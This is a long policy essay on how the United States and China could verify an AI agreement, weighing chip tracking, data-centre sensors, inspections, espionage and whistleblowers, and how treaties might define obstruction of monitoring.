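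For export controls, it is often enough to know which country a chip is in. A rival government would learn how many chips were in China, but not which buildings they were in or what they were computing. This lack of detail is useful because it gives an attacker little help. But chips on isolated military networks could not respond to location checks, so the parties would have to inspect them or agree to leave them out.

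### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator based its concerns partly on American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. It also said that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and remote shutdown were "mature". Nvidia replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

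An American proposal had already combined the two features. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who had once designed chips, was planning a bill with two parts. The first would require chip tracking, and Foster said Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology for it. The second would stop unlicensed chips from starting up. A draft of a related bill, the Chip Security Act, was milder. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process. That would not have reassured a Chinese buyer much, since the process would have been under American control.

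The buyer could not have settled the matter by taking a chip apart, either. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, points out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

Location checks thus became suspect mainly because China's main rival had asked for them to enforce restrictions on China, and because the same connection might carry an order to shut the chip down. The purpose of a check would be less threatening if both governments agreed to it and received the results, but the fear of a hidden off switch would remain. Baker and colleagues advise caution with monitoring tools that can also enforce a rule, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. China might also have to change its rules, because its regulator had summoned Nvidia under laws on cybersecurity, data security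 and personal information.

Congress has since moved closer to requiring chip tracking, but had not yet required it by 9 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text of the annual defence bill, released the day before, would make businesses track their chips to combat smuggling, and that the House could vote on it within days. The bill takes language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

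The Chip Security Act may not end up requiring location checks. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, and periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

The technology seems to be further along than the industry has suggested in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence,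 a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that working prototypes of location checks run on H100s. A prototype can show that the timing works, but it can't show that a determined government would be unable to extract the key.

The American plan would not be mutual, because the committee's version applies to chips in foreign countries, and those inside the United States would not have to report their location to anyone. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since a customer in China can rent a chip in Malaysia. The defence bill deals with this separately by requiring licences for remote access.

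### Sensors inside data centres

To learn what chips are doing, a monitor usually needs equipment or people on the site. In the simplest arrangement, which uses no new technology, inspectors count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if the host allowed it. However, it would show only that the chips were still there.

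Power sensors could add a check on how much work the chips do. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the work a site declares with the total computing its power use implies. A large difference would suggest undeclared work.

The comparison would have to be very accurate to check a limit. A site with 10,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, less than 4% of a 30-day month. A monitor who could account for 95% of the site's work therefore could not rule out a forbidden run. The same sensors would be accurate enough to alert the monitor if a site had spent three months on undeclared work.

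Changes in power use might also help distinguish training from serving customers. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when a state tries to disguise one as the other. It might become feasible if the monitor could briefly see the code and learn what each kind of work looks like.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. An operator could, for example, keep fast connections within each group of 128 chips but slow each group's outside link so that it could carry the text sent to customers but not the large updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. This would suit an agreement that restricts training, but it would be of little use to states that only want warning, because it prevents large runs rather than revealing them. It would also become less effective if developers learned to train models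 over slow connections, which the Oxford researchers assume they will.

### Checking work without reading it

The best evidence of what a site has computed is also its most valuable secret, because it includes the model, the code and the training data. Baker and colleagues and the Oxford researchers both suggest ways to check this evidence without revealing it. The Oxford plan combines recording equipment in each data centre with a separate, neutral data centre that the two states would build and guard together. Neither state could take data out of it alone. In outline, the check would work as follows:

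1. A device on the network, or the chip itself, converts the data from each piece of work into a short string of characters called a cryptographic commitment. Nobody can recover the data from the string, but altered data would not match it.
2. The monitor receives the strings and later chooses some pieces of work to check.
3. The host sends the code and data for those pieces to the neutral data centre, which recalculates the strings to confirm that the host has sent the originals.
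4. The neutral data centre repeats the work to see whether it gives the declared result, and tests whether it followed the rules.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

The monitor would not have to repeat everything. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the declared pieces are false and the monitor checks *n* of them at random. If repeating a false piece always exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is

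1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 4% of the pieces are false, a hundred checks give a 98% chance.

Repeating a piece of the declared work might not reveal that it is false. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need to develop tests for code and data designed to fool such checks. Honest work could also fail the check, because running a model twice does not always produce exactly the same output. The check covers only declared work, so the monitor would still need power sensors to look for undeclared work.

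The parties would also have to decide whether to rely on the chips or on separate devices. Leading chips already have "confidential computing" features, which let two parties run a calculation without seeing each other's data. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But both states would have to trust the manufacturer, which China declined to do in the H20 dispute. They might also have to replace chips that were not secure enough, and 10,000 H100s cost more than $300 million at mid-2025 prices.

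Separate devices avoid part of this problem because they don't need the most advanced manufacturing. The two states could make them together in an older chip factory, where each could watch the other, and attach them to chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart describe a version that puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The table gives their estimates and the Oxford researchers' estimates of when various kinds of equipment could be ready.

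| Equipment | Time needed | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | None, once inspectors have access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Devices outside the chip | Perhaps only several months of focused work to design, build and install | Oxford researchers |
| A secure processor next to each chip | Less than two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| The whole scheme, including a neutral data centre | A few years of serious effort | Oxford researchers |
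| New features inside chips | Several years before enough chips have them | Oxford researchers |

The estimate of several months is probably too optimistic for equipment that must withstand attacks by a government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the chip features and the separate devices until researchers make substantial progress. The cost of installing the network devices on a large scale is even less certain, and the Oxford researchers list it among the open questions.

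Baker and colleagues treat chip features, network devices and power sensors with repeated work as three of six "layers" of verification. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence work. Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, so that a state would have to defeat all six to cheat safely. But the layers are not completely independent, because a government that controlled a building well enough to deceive the sensors might also control the people who worked there.

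### Inspectors and code review

These sensors would be better at detecting a large training run than at detecting that AI had begun to do a laboratory's research. Evidence of AI doing research is mostly in code, internal documents and the instructions that staff give to their models. Scher considers how inspectors could examine such material to enforce a ban on certain kinds of AI research.

Under the mildest option, a laboratory keeps records of its meetings, code changes and chip use, and hands over selected records on request. Scher expects this to be easier to accept than permanent auditors but less convincing, since the laboratory writes the records. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by requiring members to declare relevant activities and show inspectors their records.

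That convention also lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and the inspected state may not refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so it is hard to know how well the provision would work in a crisis. Short notice matters because a host that knows the date can prepare. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, criticizes the Chip Security Act on the same grounds, since its "periodic" audits would not have to be unannounced.

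Permanent auditors would see more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But those inspectors work for their own government and could learn fewer valuable secrets than AI auditors could.

Scher therefore prefers automated review. An AI system would read all the code at a laboratory and report only whether it had found prohibited research. The same kind of tool might report how much of the research was being done by AI, which would be more useful to states that wanted warning. Software that looks for bugs in code already works in a similar way. But the inspectors would have to confirm that the laboratory had submitted all its code, and trust that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the reviewing system.

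An even more intrusive method is to scan everything that goes into and comes out of a laboratory's models. This could show directly whether AI was designing new AI. Many companies already scan their own services for misuse, so Scher thinks they could fairly easily scan for AI research too. Proving to outsiders that the scan covered every chip would be much harder. Scanning would also expose every customer's private work to the scanner. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

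States could make inspections less risky by keeping AI facilities away from other secrets, such as advanced military equipment. The Oxford researchers also suggest studying the use of data centres in shipping containers, which a military could move to an undisclosed place while monitoring continued. Hiding the data centres would protect them from attack, but it would also prevent surprise inspections.

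### The five tests

The table applies the five tests for a protected method, treating sensors separately from inspectors because they expose such different things.

| Test | Electricity records | Chip tracking | Sensors and repeated work | Inspectors and code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Useful for checking suspected sites above 10 MW | Good for the total number of chips, poor for their use | Good for large runs at declared sites, if the equipment works | Best for showing how much research AI is doing |
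| Reveals few other secrets | Good if utilities answer only narrow questions | Reveals orders, stockpiles and shortages | Good in theory, if the neutral data centre is secure | Poor, though automated review would help |
| Gives little help to an attack | Complete records would show how each site gets its power | Good if it locates chips only by country | Installing and checking the devices would reveal the layout | Poor, because visitors see the inside of the building |
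| Hard to obstruct unnoticed | Poor, because the host supplies the records | Fairly good at factories, doubtful for location checks | Unproven until experts have tried to defeat it | A refused visit is obvious, but withheld code is not |
| Burdens both sides comparably | Fairly even | Uneven while China depends on foreign chips that it doesn't trust | Fairly even if both install equipment they built together | Costly for both, since China is more secretive and American laboratories may have more to steal |

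These methods are much easier to obstruct than satellites because the host can end the monitoring whenever it likes. It has most reason to do so when it is close to building something its rival would fear. The pandemic's effect on New START's inspections showed that real interruptions can be harder to interpret than those in Coe and Vaynman's model. A state that wanted to stop monitoring of its AI development could blame, perhaps truthfully, a faulty sensor or a security breach at the neutral data centre.

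A state could also let the monitoring lapse without removing anything. Developers regularly replace their chips with better ones, and a device designed for one generation may not fit the next. A state that promised only to leave the existing devices alone could keep its promise while moving all its important work to new chips without them.

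## Could spying and hacking be tolerated?

The best evidence that AI is speeding up a rival's research is in test results, internal messages and what a few hundred people know. Satellites cannot photograph these, and few laboratories would show them to a foreign inspector, but spies and hackers can sometimes obtain them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set up a joint technical body to check compliance, but it still expects the United States and China to keep checking each other with their own intelligence services.

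### Human sources

An employee can tell a foreign government what a test result means, whether managers believe it and what they plan to do next. Soviet agents in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, described the plutonium bomb to Moscow before the first test in July 1945. They warned Moscow about the weapon, but also gave it the design that Soviet engineers copied for their own first bomb in 1949.

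No treaty forbids peacetime espionage in general. Almost every state practises it abroad and punishes it at home as a serious crime. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects spies with diplomatic status from prosecution, so the host state can only expel them. Other spies and local recruits can go to prison.

A promise not to impede human spying would mean leaving known informants in their jobs. AI companies are instead tightening their defences against spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services to watch its own staff. Meta's superintelligence researchers work in a building that other employees can't enter. Anthropic warned investors that it expected people to keep applying for jobs under false identities.

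However, a government doesn't need its rival's consent to welcome informants who get out. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 American law that admits up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with weapons expertise.

### Intercepted communications

Intercepted messages could help uncover a secret project, for instance by showing that researchers from several companies have begun to work together. They are less likely to show what the project has achieved, because a careful laboratory encrypts its messages.

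Whether intercepting signals is legal depends largely on where it is done. A satellite or a ship on the high seas can collect signals without entering anyone's territory. Collecting them from an embassy is more legally doubtful, because diplomats must respect the host country's laws. Under the definition of national technical means that Scher and colleagues use, a non-interference clause would probably protect satellites that intercept signals as well as those that take photographs.

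That clause would not stop a laboratory from encrypting its messages. START I largely banned encryption of the radio signals from missile tests, but those signals carried only data about the missile. A similar ban for AI laboratories would expose customer data, passwords and research to anyone listening. States could still promise not to attack the listening equipment, but that would be a small concession and would reveal little.

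### Computer intrusion

Someone inside a laboratory's network could read its test results and see how much of its research was being done by AI. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology.

The Tallinn Manual, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the way a state carries it out may be. Governments disagree about whether entering a foreign network is enough to violate sovereignty. The United States and China came closest to a rule of their own in September 2015, when each said it would not hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The pledge did not cover spying for national security, and American officials later accused China of breaking it. The distinction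 between commercial and national security spying would be hard to apply to an AI laboratory, whose secrets are valuable to both companies and armies.

The US government objects even to copying that requires no break-in, such as distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models through millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*). The agencies called the practice malicious and recommended countermeasures.

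A laboratory that did not obstruct hacking would have to leave known security flaws unrepaired. Few companies would agree to this, and criminals could use the same flaws.

### The case for leaky laboratories

Barnett and Scher, however, raise the open question of how much security would suit laboratories in the kind of standoff that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction describes. They suggest that "relatively weak security" might be useful because it would let countries spy on each other, as long as it still protected models and key secrets from other thieves.

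One argument for tolerating spying is that governments act recklessly when they don't know how far their rivals have got. A comment on *Nuclear espionage and AI governance* points out that without effective spying, neither side would know whether it was ahead. Each would cautiously assume that the other was at least level, spend as little as it could on safety, and perhaps consider drastic action. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that leaks might also make winning less attractive, because a winner whose model is easy to steal will not stay ahead for long, but it claims only that this effect is plausible.

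*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against an American government project to build superintelligence, in part because rivals may keep pace if they can spy on the project and may attack it if they can't. This suggests that total secrecy could be provocative.

American laboratories may already have roughly the security that Barnett and Scher describe, although nobody planned it. The research institute RAND uses a five-level scale to rate how well a developer protects a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces. Level 3 should stop criminals but not a capable state. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below that level. Anthropic objected that RAND made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems, according to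 *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). But Anthropic had said in its own August risk report that its safeguards did not cover the most sophisticated state attacks.

### A photograph is not a missile, but a copy is a model

Arnold warns that relying on leaks is risky because a spy who can assess a model may also be able to steal it. Unlike a satellite photograph of a missile, a copy of a model's weights works as well as the original for anyone with enough chips to run it.

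Theft could shrink or erase the leading country's margin in a race, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that the leader has a model that could produce a decisive successor in 6 months. Its rival needs 15 months to build an equally good model and, with a third as many chips, another 18 months to produce the successor. The rival is 33 months away, so the leader could spend up to 27 months on safety tests or negotiations and still finish first. If the rival steals the model today, that margin falls to 12 months. If the two countries have equal numbers of chips, the theft removes the margin.

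If the rival had only looked at the model, it would still be 33 months away. It would be better informed, though perhaps frightened enough to consider sabotage. Looking without stealing would provide most of the benefit that Barnett and Scher hope for and avoid most of the harm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a similar distinction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their example of an escalation ladder puts reading a developer's communications on the lowest rung and stealing weights one rung higher, alongside covert sabotage. A laboratory that finds an intruder may be unable to tell which of these the intruder has done.

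It would also be hard to set security so that only rival states could get in. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few outside contractors gained unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic received a tip in April 2026. The contractors did not take the model's weights, but the case shows that states are not the only ones who can get past security. AI is making such people more capable, because attackers who use it can work faster and with fewer resources, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* observes. Whoever steals a model may also have it stolen from them, and nobody can recall the copies.

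Most security specialists want to close the gap. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank priorities, and the top one was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security, but the ranking is not surprising. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* had already argued in 2024 that laboratories were practically handing their secrets to China.

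Laboratories have been slow to follow this advice partly because strong security gets in the way of research. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, it means that staff discuss ideas with fewer colleagues, see fewer results from other teams, and may not be able to use the newest models in their own work. If laboratories accept these restrictions only once the danger is obvious, their rivals will lose sight of the research just as it becomes most alarming. This seems a stronger reason to agree on other ways of monitoring than to keep security weak.

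### Watching or preparing to attack?

An intruder who can read a laboratory's files may also be able to change them, whereas a satellite camera can't damage the missile it photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues describe espionage as the way a state learns what to sabotage. They want rivals to make their escalation ladders clear so that nobody misreads an attack. That would help more with attacks whose effects are visible than with an intruder who has not yet done anything, because the laboratory would have to guess what the intruder meant to do.

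Investigators sometimes infer a hack's purpose from its target. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American infrastructure, including water and energy systems, to prepare to disrupt them in a crisis. The agencies concluded this partly because they thought the targets made little sense for ordinary spying. China denied involvement. The same reasoning would fail at an AI laboratory, because a laboratory is an excellent target for both spying and sabotage.

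Suppose American engineers find a Chinese intruder three weeks before an important training run ends. If the intruder is only reading data, removing it will leave Beijing with less information at a tense moment. But leaving it alone could ruin months of work if it is there to corrupt the run, so the engineers will almost certainly remove it. Beijing may then conclude that the Americans have something to hide.

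Large training runs often fail, as Meta's did, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that the runs' results are hard to predict even without bugs. They see this as cover for sabotage, but it could also lead a government that knows about an intruder to mistake an accident for an attack.

### Whistleblowers

People inside a laboratory can also provide information without working for a foreign intelligence service. Scher recommends secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, with rewards and an offer of asylum for the whistleblower's family. The rewards are modelled on an American financial regulator's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programmes could work even if a state split its development among small clusters, which satellites would probably miss.

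States often regard whistleblowers who expose their secret projects as traitors. Israeli agents abducted Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who described Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, and he was sentenced to 18 years in prison. An AI agreement would therefore need a narrow promise, such as not to punish anyone who reports an undeclared training run to a joint body. Leaders could reinforce it by publicly ordering people to report violations. Scher cites a precedent from 1973, when the CIA's director directed all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

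A government could easily and quietly break a promise not to punish whistleblowers by punishing them for some other offence. A lack of reports might mean either that there was nothing to report or that everyone was afraid to report it.

### Interviews

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. A representative of the inspected state attends and may object to questions that seem irrelevant. Scher suggests similar interviews with AI researchers, overseen by their home country to prevent misconduct. Interviewers could ask narrow questions, such as whether a laboratory has trained a model above a declared size.

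Having a government official present at an interview protects secrets but discourages people from speaking frankly. The United Nations tried to avoid this in Iraq in 2002 by demanding private interviews, abroad if necessary. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that the people his team had asked to interview in Baghdad would not speak without an Iraqi official present. They may have been hiding something, or may have feared what would happen to them if they spoke alone.

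Lie detectors would not solve the problem. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their staff, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even weak evidence from a polygraph could justify a closer look. Interviews would be more useful if researchers at several laboratories answered the same questions, because it is harder for many people to keep a false story consistent. But a foreign intelligence service could use the list of interviewees to choose whom to recruit.

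### Publications

Reading what a rival publishes is the least controversial way to learn about its research. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific literature to help check for undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI.

Companies sometimes publish information that spies would want. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its risk report that it had a stronger model it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also said it was less confident than before in its assessment of the risks, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

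A state can also learn from what its rivals stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Situational Awareness treats the same secrecy as a model, recounting how physicists tried to keep their results from the Nazis. That secrecy may have slowed Germany, but it also alerted Flyorov to a possible bomb project.

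Governments could promise not to stop laboratories from publishing certain facts, such as the existence of an unreleased model, its approximate size and its results on agreed tests. They would not need to let anyone publish the methods. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) similarly says companies should disclose dangerous capabilities and how they decide to build larger models, without sharing everything. Broader secrecy rules could prevent these disclosures. Scher also considers reviewing sensitive research before publication to stop dangerous methods from spreading. If reviewers were too cautious, they would remove the evidence that rivals were relying on.

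### Tolerance without a clause

The superpowers left each other's satellites alone for almost a decade before they promised to do so, so a similar unwritten arrangement might be possible for espionage. A limited one already exists. States expel, imprison and sometimes exchange the spies they catch, but they rarely treat spying as a reason for war. In 2010, the United States exchanged ten Russian agents for four prisoners held by Russia without a serious crisis.

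For AI, this kind of tolerance would mean that a government could strengthen its laboratories' security and prosecute spies, but would not treat espionage alone as grounds for sabotage or a military response. Rivals might come to understand that stealing weights or altering a training run would bring a harsher response than reading messages. A written clause could hardly achieve this, because no government wants to sign anything that appears to authorise spying on its own companies.

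But satellites were easier to tolerate. Each side could recognise the other's satellites and knew roughly what they did, whereas an unwritten rule against stealing or altering a model depends on knowing what an intruder has done, which is harder to tell. Companies also own most American AI laboratories and have to protect their customers, so they can't be expected to observe an understanding between governments that they may never have heard of.

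### The five tests

The table separates espionage from the milder methods, which need some cooperation.

| Test | Human spies | Intercepted communications | Computer intrusion | Whistleblowers and interviews | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Good, especially on intentions | Fair for finding hidden projects | Potentially the best on research progress | Good if people are free to talk | Fair, since the laboratory chooses what to publish |
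| Reveals few other secrets | Poor | Poor | Very poor, because the intruder may take the model | Good if the questions are narrow | Good |
| Gives little help to an attack | Poor | Fair | Very poor, because the same access can serve for sabotage | Fair, but may identify key staff | Good |
| Hard to obstruct unnoticed | Poor, since an informant may pass on false information | Poor, because encryption is routine | Poor, since the host may plant false files | A refused interview is obvious, but intimidation is not | Sudden silence is noticeable, but selective silence is not |
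| Burdens both sides comparably | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain, since outsiders can't compare the two sides' security well | Probably heavier for China, which tolerates less dissent | Fairly even if both publish the same facts |

Computer intrusion may be the most informative method here, but neither it nor human spying belongs on a list of protected methods. Interception needs no separate entry if the list already protects satellites. The remaining candidates are narrow promises about whistleblowers, interviews and publications, which would be most useful for checking suspicions raised by other methods.

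Leaving espionage off the list could cause a dispute, because one government might take the omission as a promise to stop spying. The parties could avoid this by stating that the list neither permits nor forbids any method it doesn't mention.

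## What would count as obstructing a protected method?

Two governments that have agreed which methods to protect must still agree which acts count as obstructing them. Firing a laser at a satellite's camera clearly counts. A new roof over cooling equipment is a harder case, because it may keep off the rain and also prevent analysts from counting the fans in satellite images.

### What the draft agreement says

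Article X of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues repeats the 1972 promises not to interfere with national technical means or to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede them. A division of the joint technical body receives reports from the parties' intelligence services. Parties may choose to help each other monitor countries outside the agreement.

The draft omits the 1972 exemption for existing construction practices, so a state could not defend an enclosed cooling plant by saying that its companies have always built them that way. The draft also defines national technical means to include "cyber" capabilities. A government could therefore argue that a laboratory interferes with protected monitoring when it removes a foreign hacker from its network. The clause covers only monitoring consistent with international law, but governments disagree about whether international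 law permits hacking.

Article X also protects informants. Parties must prevent retaliation, including dismissal, prosecution and imprisonment, against anyone who in good faith gives "the coalition or a Party" credible information about a violation. This would cover a Chinese engineer who went straight to the American government, or an American engineer who went straight to the Chinese government. Non-disclosure agreements would not prevent such reports.

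The draft does not define "interfere" or "deliberate concealment", but other articles prohibit specific ways of hiding chips. Parties may not split up a cluster to avoid declaring it, move chips between sites to defeat monitoring, or destroy chips without supervision. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient chips, partly because they use less electricity, which would make a data centre easier to conceal.

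### Why "deliberate" is hard to prove

The 1979 SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, describes deliberate concealment as measures "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification". This definition is circular, so it did not help anyone recognise a deliberate act.

Intent is hard to prove because most kinds of concealment have another use. In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained about shelters that American crews had put over missile silos during modernisation work. The United States replied that the shelters kept out the weather, and in 1977 it made them smaller. A shelter can keep out the weather and hide a silo at the same time, so the Soviet Union would have needed internal documents or a witness to show that the Americans meant to hide something.

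Apparent interference can also be accidental. In late 1975, intense infrared light from the Soviet Union reached American early-warning satellites, and some people speculated that Soviet lasers had blinded them. The Pentagon concluded that the light came from fires at broken gas pipelines.

### Judging the effect or banning the act

Later texts relied less on motive. SALT II prohibited covering a missile silo with any shelter that impeded verification, whatever the shelter's purpose. The *New START Treaty* of 2010, reprinted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, dropped the word "deliberate" and prohibited "concealment measures that impede verification". It exempted shelters that protected weapons from the weather.

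The rules on missile-test signals went further. SALT II let each side encrypt them unless doing so deliberately denied information and impeded verification, which left much open to dispute. START I prohibited "any practice that denies full access" to the data, according to a State Department summary quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*. Under START I, an accuser had only to show that the other side had withheld data.

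A rule based on effects covers tricks that nobody has thought of yet, but it also covers innocent changes. A company that switched its cooling from rooftop fans to lake water to save electricity could break it. A government would also find it awkward to complain, because saying that it can no longer see something reveals how well it could see before.

A list of banned acts avoids both problems, since anyone can check whether a roof exists. But a state can get around the list with an act that isn't on it.

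For AI, the parties could combine the two approaches:

- Nobody may jam, blind or damage a protected monitoring tool, or feed it false data, for any reason.
- At data centres above an agreed size, nobody may cover outdoor cooling equipment, disguise the building, or hide the chips inside another industrial site.
- If any other change makes a protected method less informative, the state responsible gives notice and supplies the missing information in another way.

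The last of these rules would allow the company's switch to lake water if its government reported the new system's cooling capacity. New START had a milder version, which required a party that realised its actions might look ambiguous to take steps to prevent misunderstanding, such as explaining them in advance.

The draft agreement contains a much stricter effects-based rule for declared sites. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, even if nobody is at fault. This rule gives the owner a strong reason to keep the monitoring working, but it makes sense only in an agreement that restricts AI.

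### Sorting the hard cases

The table applies this approach to eight acts. Several would count as obstruction only if the parties' promise covered other methods as well as satellites.

| Act | Category | Innocent reason | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming a satellite | Interference | None in peacetime, though accidents happen | Ban it |
| Roofing over cooling equipment | Concealment | Weather, noise, or secrecy from competitors | Ban it at large sites unless the state reports the cooling capacity |
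| Building underground for protection | Ordinary if the state declares the site, otherwise concealment | Protection from missiles and drones | Require a declaration before digging starts |
| Generating power off the grid | Ordinary | Long waits for a grid connection | Require large sites to report their own generation |
| Encrypting traffic | Ordinary | Protecting customers and research | Allow it, but let the monitor read the agreed sensors |
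| Classifying energy data | Ordinary, unless the state has promised to share the data | Protecting the grid from attack | Answer questions about particular addresses in private |
| Limiting commercial satellite imagery | Ordinary if only governments' own satellites have protection | Hiding military operations | Exempt pictures of data centres |
| Punishing an informant | Interference if the list protects the person's report, otherwise ordinary | Deterring espionage | Protect only reports of violations, not other secrets |

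A ban on off-grid power would do little for a government with good satellites, which can photograph the generators.

Limits on commercial satellite imagery mainly affect observers without satellites of their own. From 1997, an American law limited how detailed the images of Israel sold by American companies could be, and regulators relaxed the limit in 2020. A similar rule would hardly affect the United States or China, but it would matter a great deal to civilian groups such as Epoch AI and to smaller countries that wanted to check what the two powers told them.

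The list of banned acts includes hiding chips inside another industrial site because of cases like the aluminium smelter, where 10 megawatts of computing would barely show in the electricity records. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI chips apart even from other computers, since power readings for a whole building reveal little about the chips if something else there uses a lot of electricity. START I set a precedent by not allowing long-range missiles at space-launch sites. The draft agreement asks parties only to "aim to avoid" mixing AI chips with other computers, because many data centres already contain both.

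### Bunkers and submarines

In a research question about preventing "secret or hardened" AI development, Barnett and Scher ask whether states could, for example, agree not to put data centres "on submarines or in bunkers". Rivals can't monitor a site they don't know about, but they may know exactly where a hardened site is and only find it difficult to destroy. A ban on hardened sites would therefore do more to preserve the threat of sabotage than to help monitoring. The standoff that Barnett and Scher analyse depends on that threat.

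Underground silos protected the superpowers' missiles, but satellites could still find them because crews dug the silos in the open. A rule for AI would similarly let a state build data centres underground if it declared the site first and left the power connections and cooling outlets visible. Governments would probably accept this more readily than a complete ban on building underground, especially since the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in March.

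States would give up less by banning data centres at sea, because the existing ones are small. SALT II set a precedent for ruling out a type of location by banning missile launchers on the ocean floor and on the beds of lakes and rivers. The draft agreement suggests a less direct test, based on whether inspectors could reach the chips within 12 hours from an airport with international flights, which they could not do if the chips were on a submarine on patrol.

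It would be hard to check that a state was obeying either ban, since satellites may well miss a secret bunker. The bans would be more useful once a bunker had been discovered, because the accuser would have to show only that it contained a data centre, not why the state had put it there.

### When companies own the sites

Governments could decide how to build their missile silos, but private companies build most American data centres and have their own reasons for secrecy. A cloud provider may cover its equipment so that competitors can't estimate its capacity, and a laboratory may fire an engineer who talks to outsiders.

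In the draft agreement, the promise not to interfere or conceal binds "each Party", which means each state. The article on training also requires states to stop companies in their jurisdiction from breaking the limits. The difference may be an oversight, but it would let a government say that a company built the roof and that the state concealed nothing. Its rival could not know whether an official had asked for the roof. The parties could instead make each state responsible for any obstruction on its territory, whoever caused it.

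States would then need laws to control their companies. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States passed such a law in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. But companies can block an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against a protocol for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001. AI companies would have similar fears, although a rule about roofs would expose much less than laboratory inspections.

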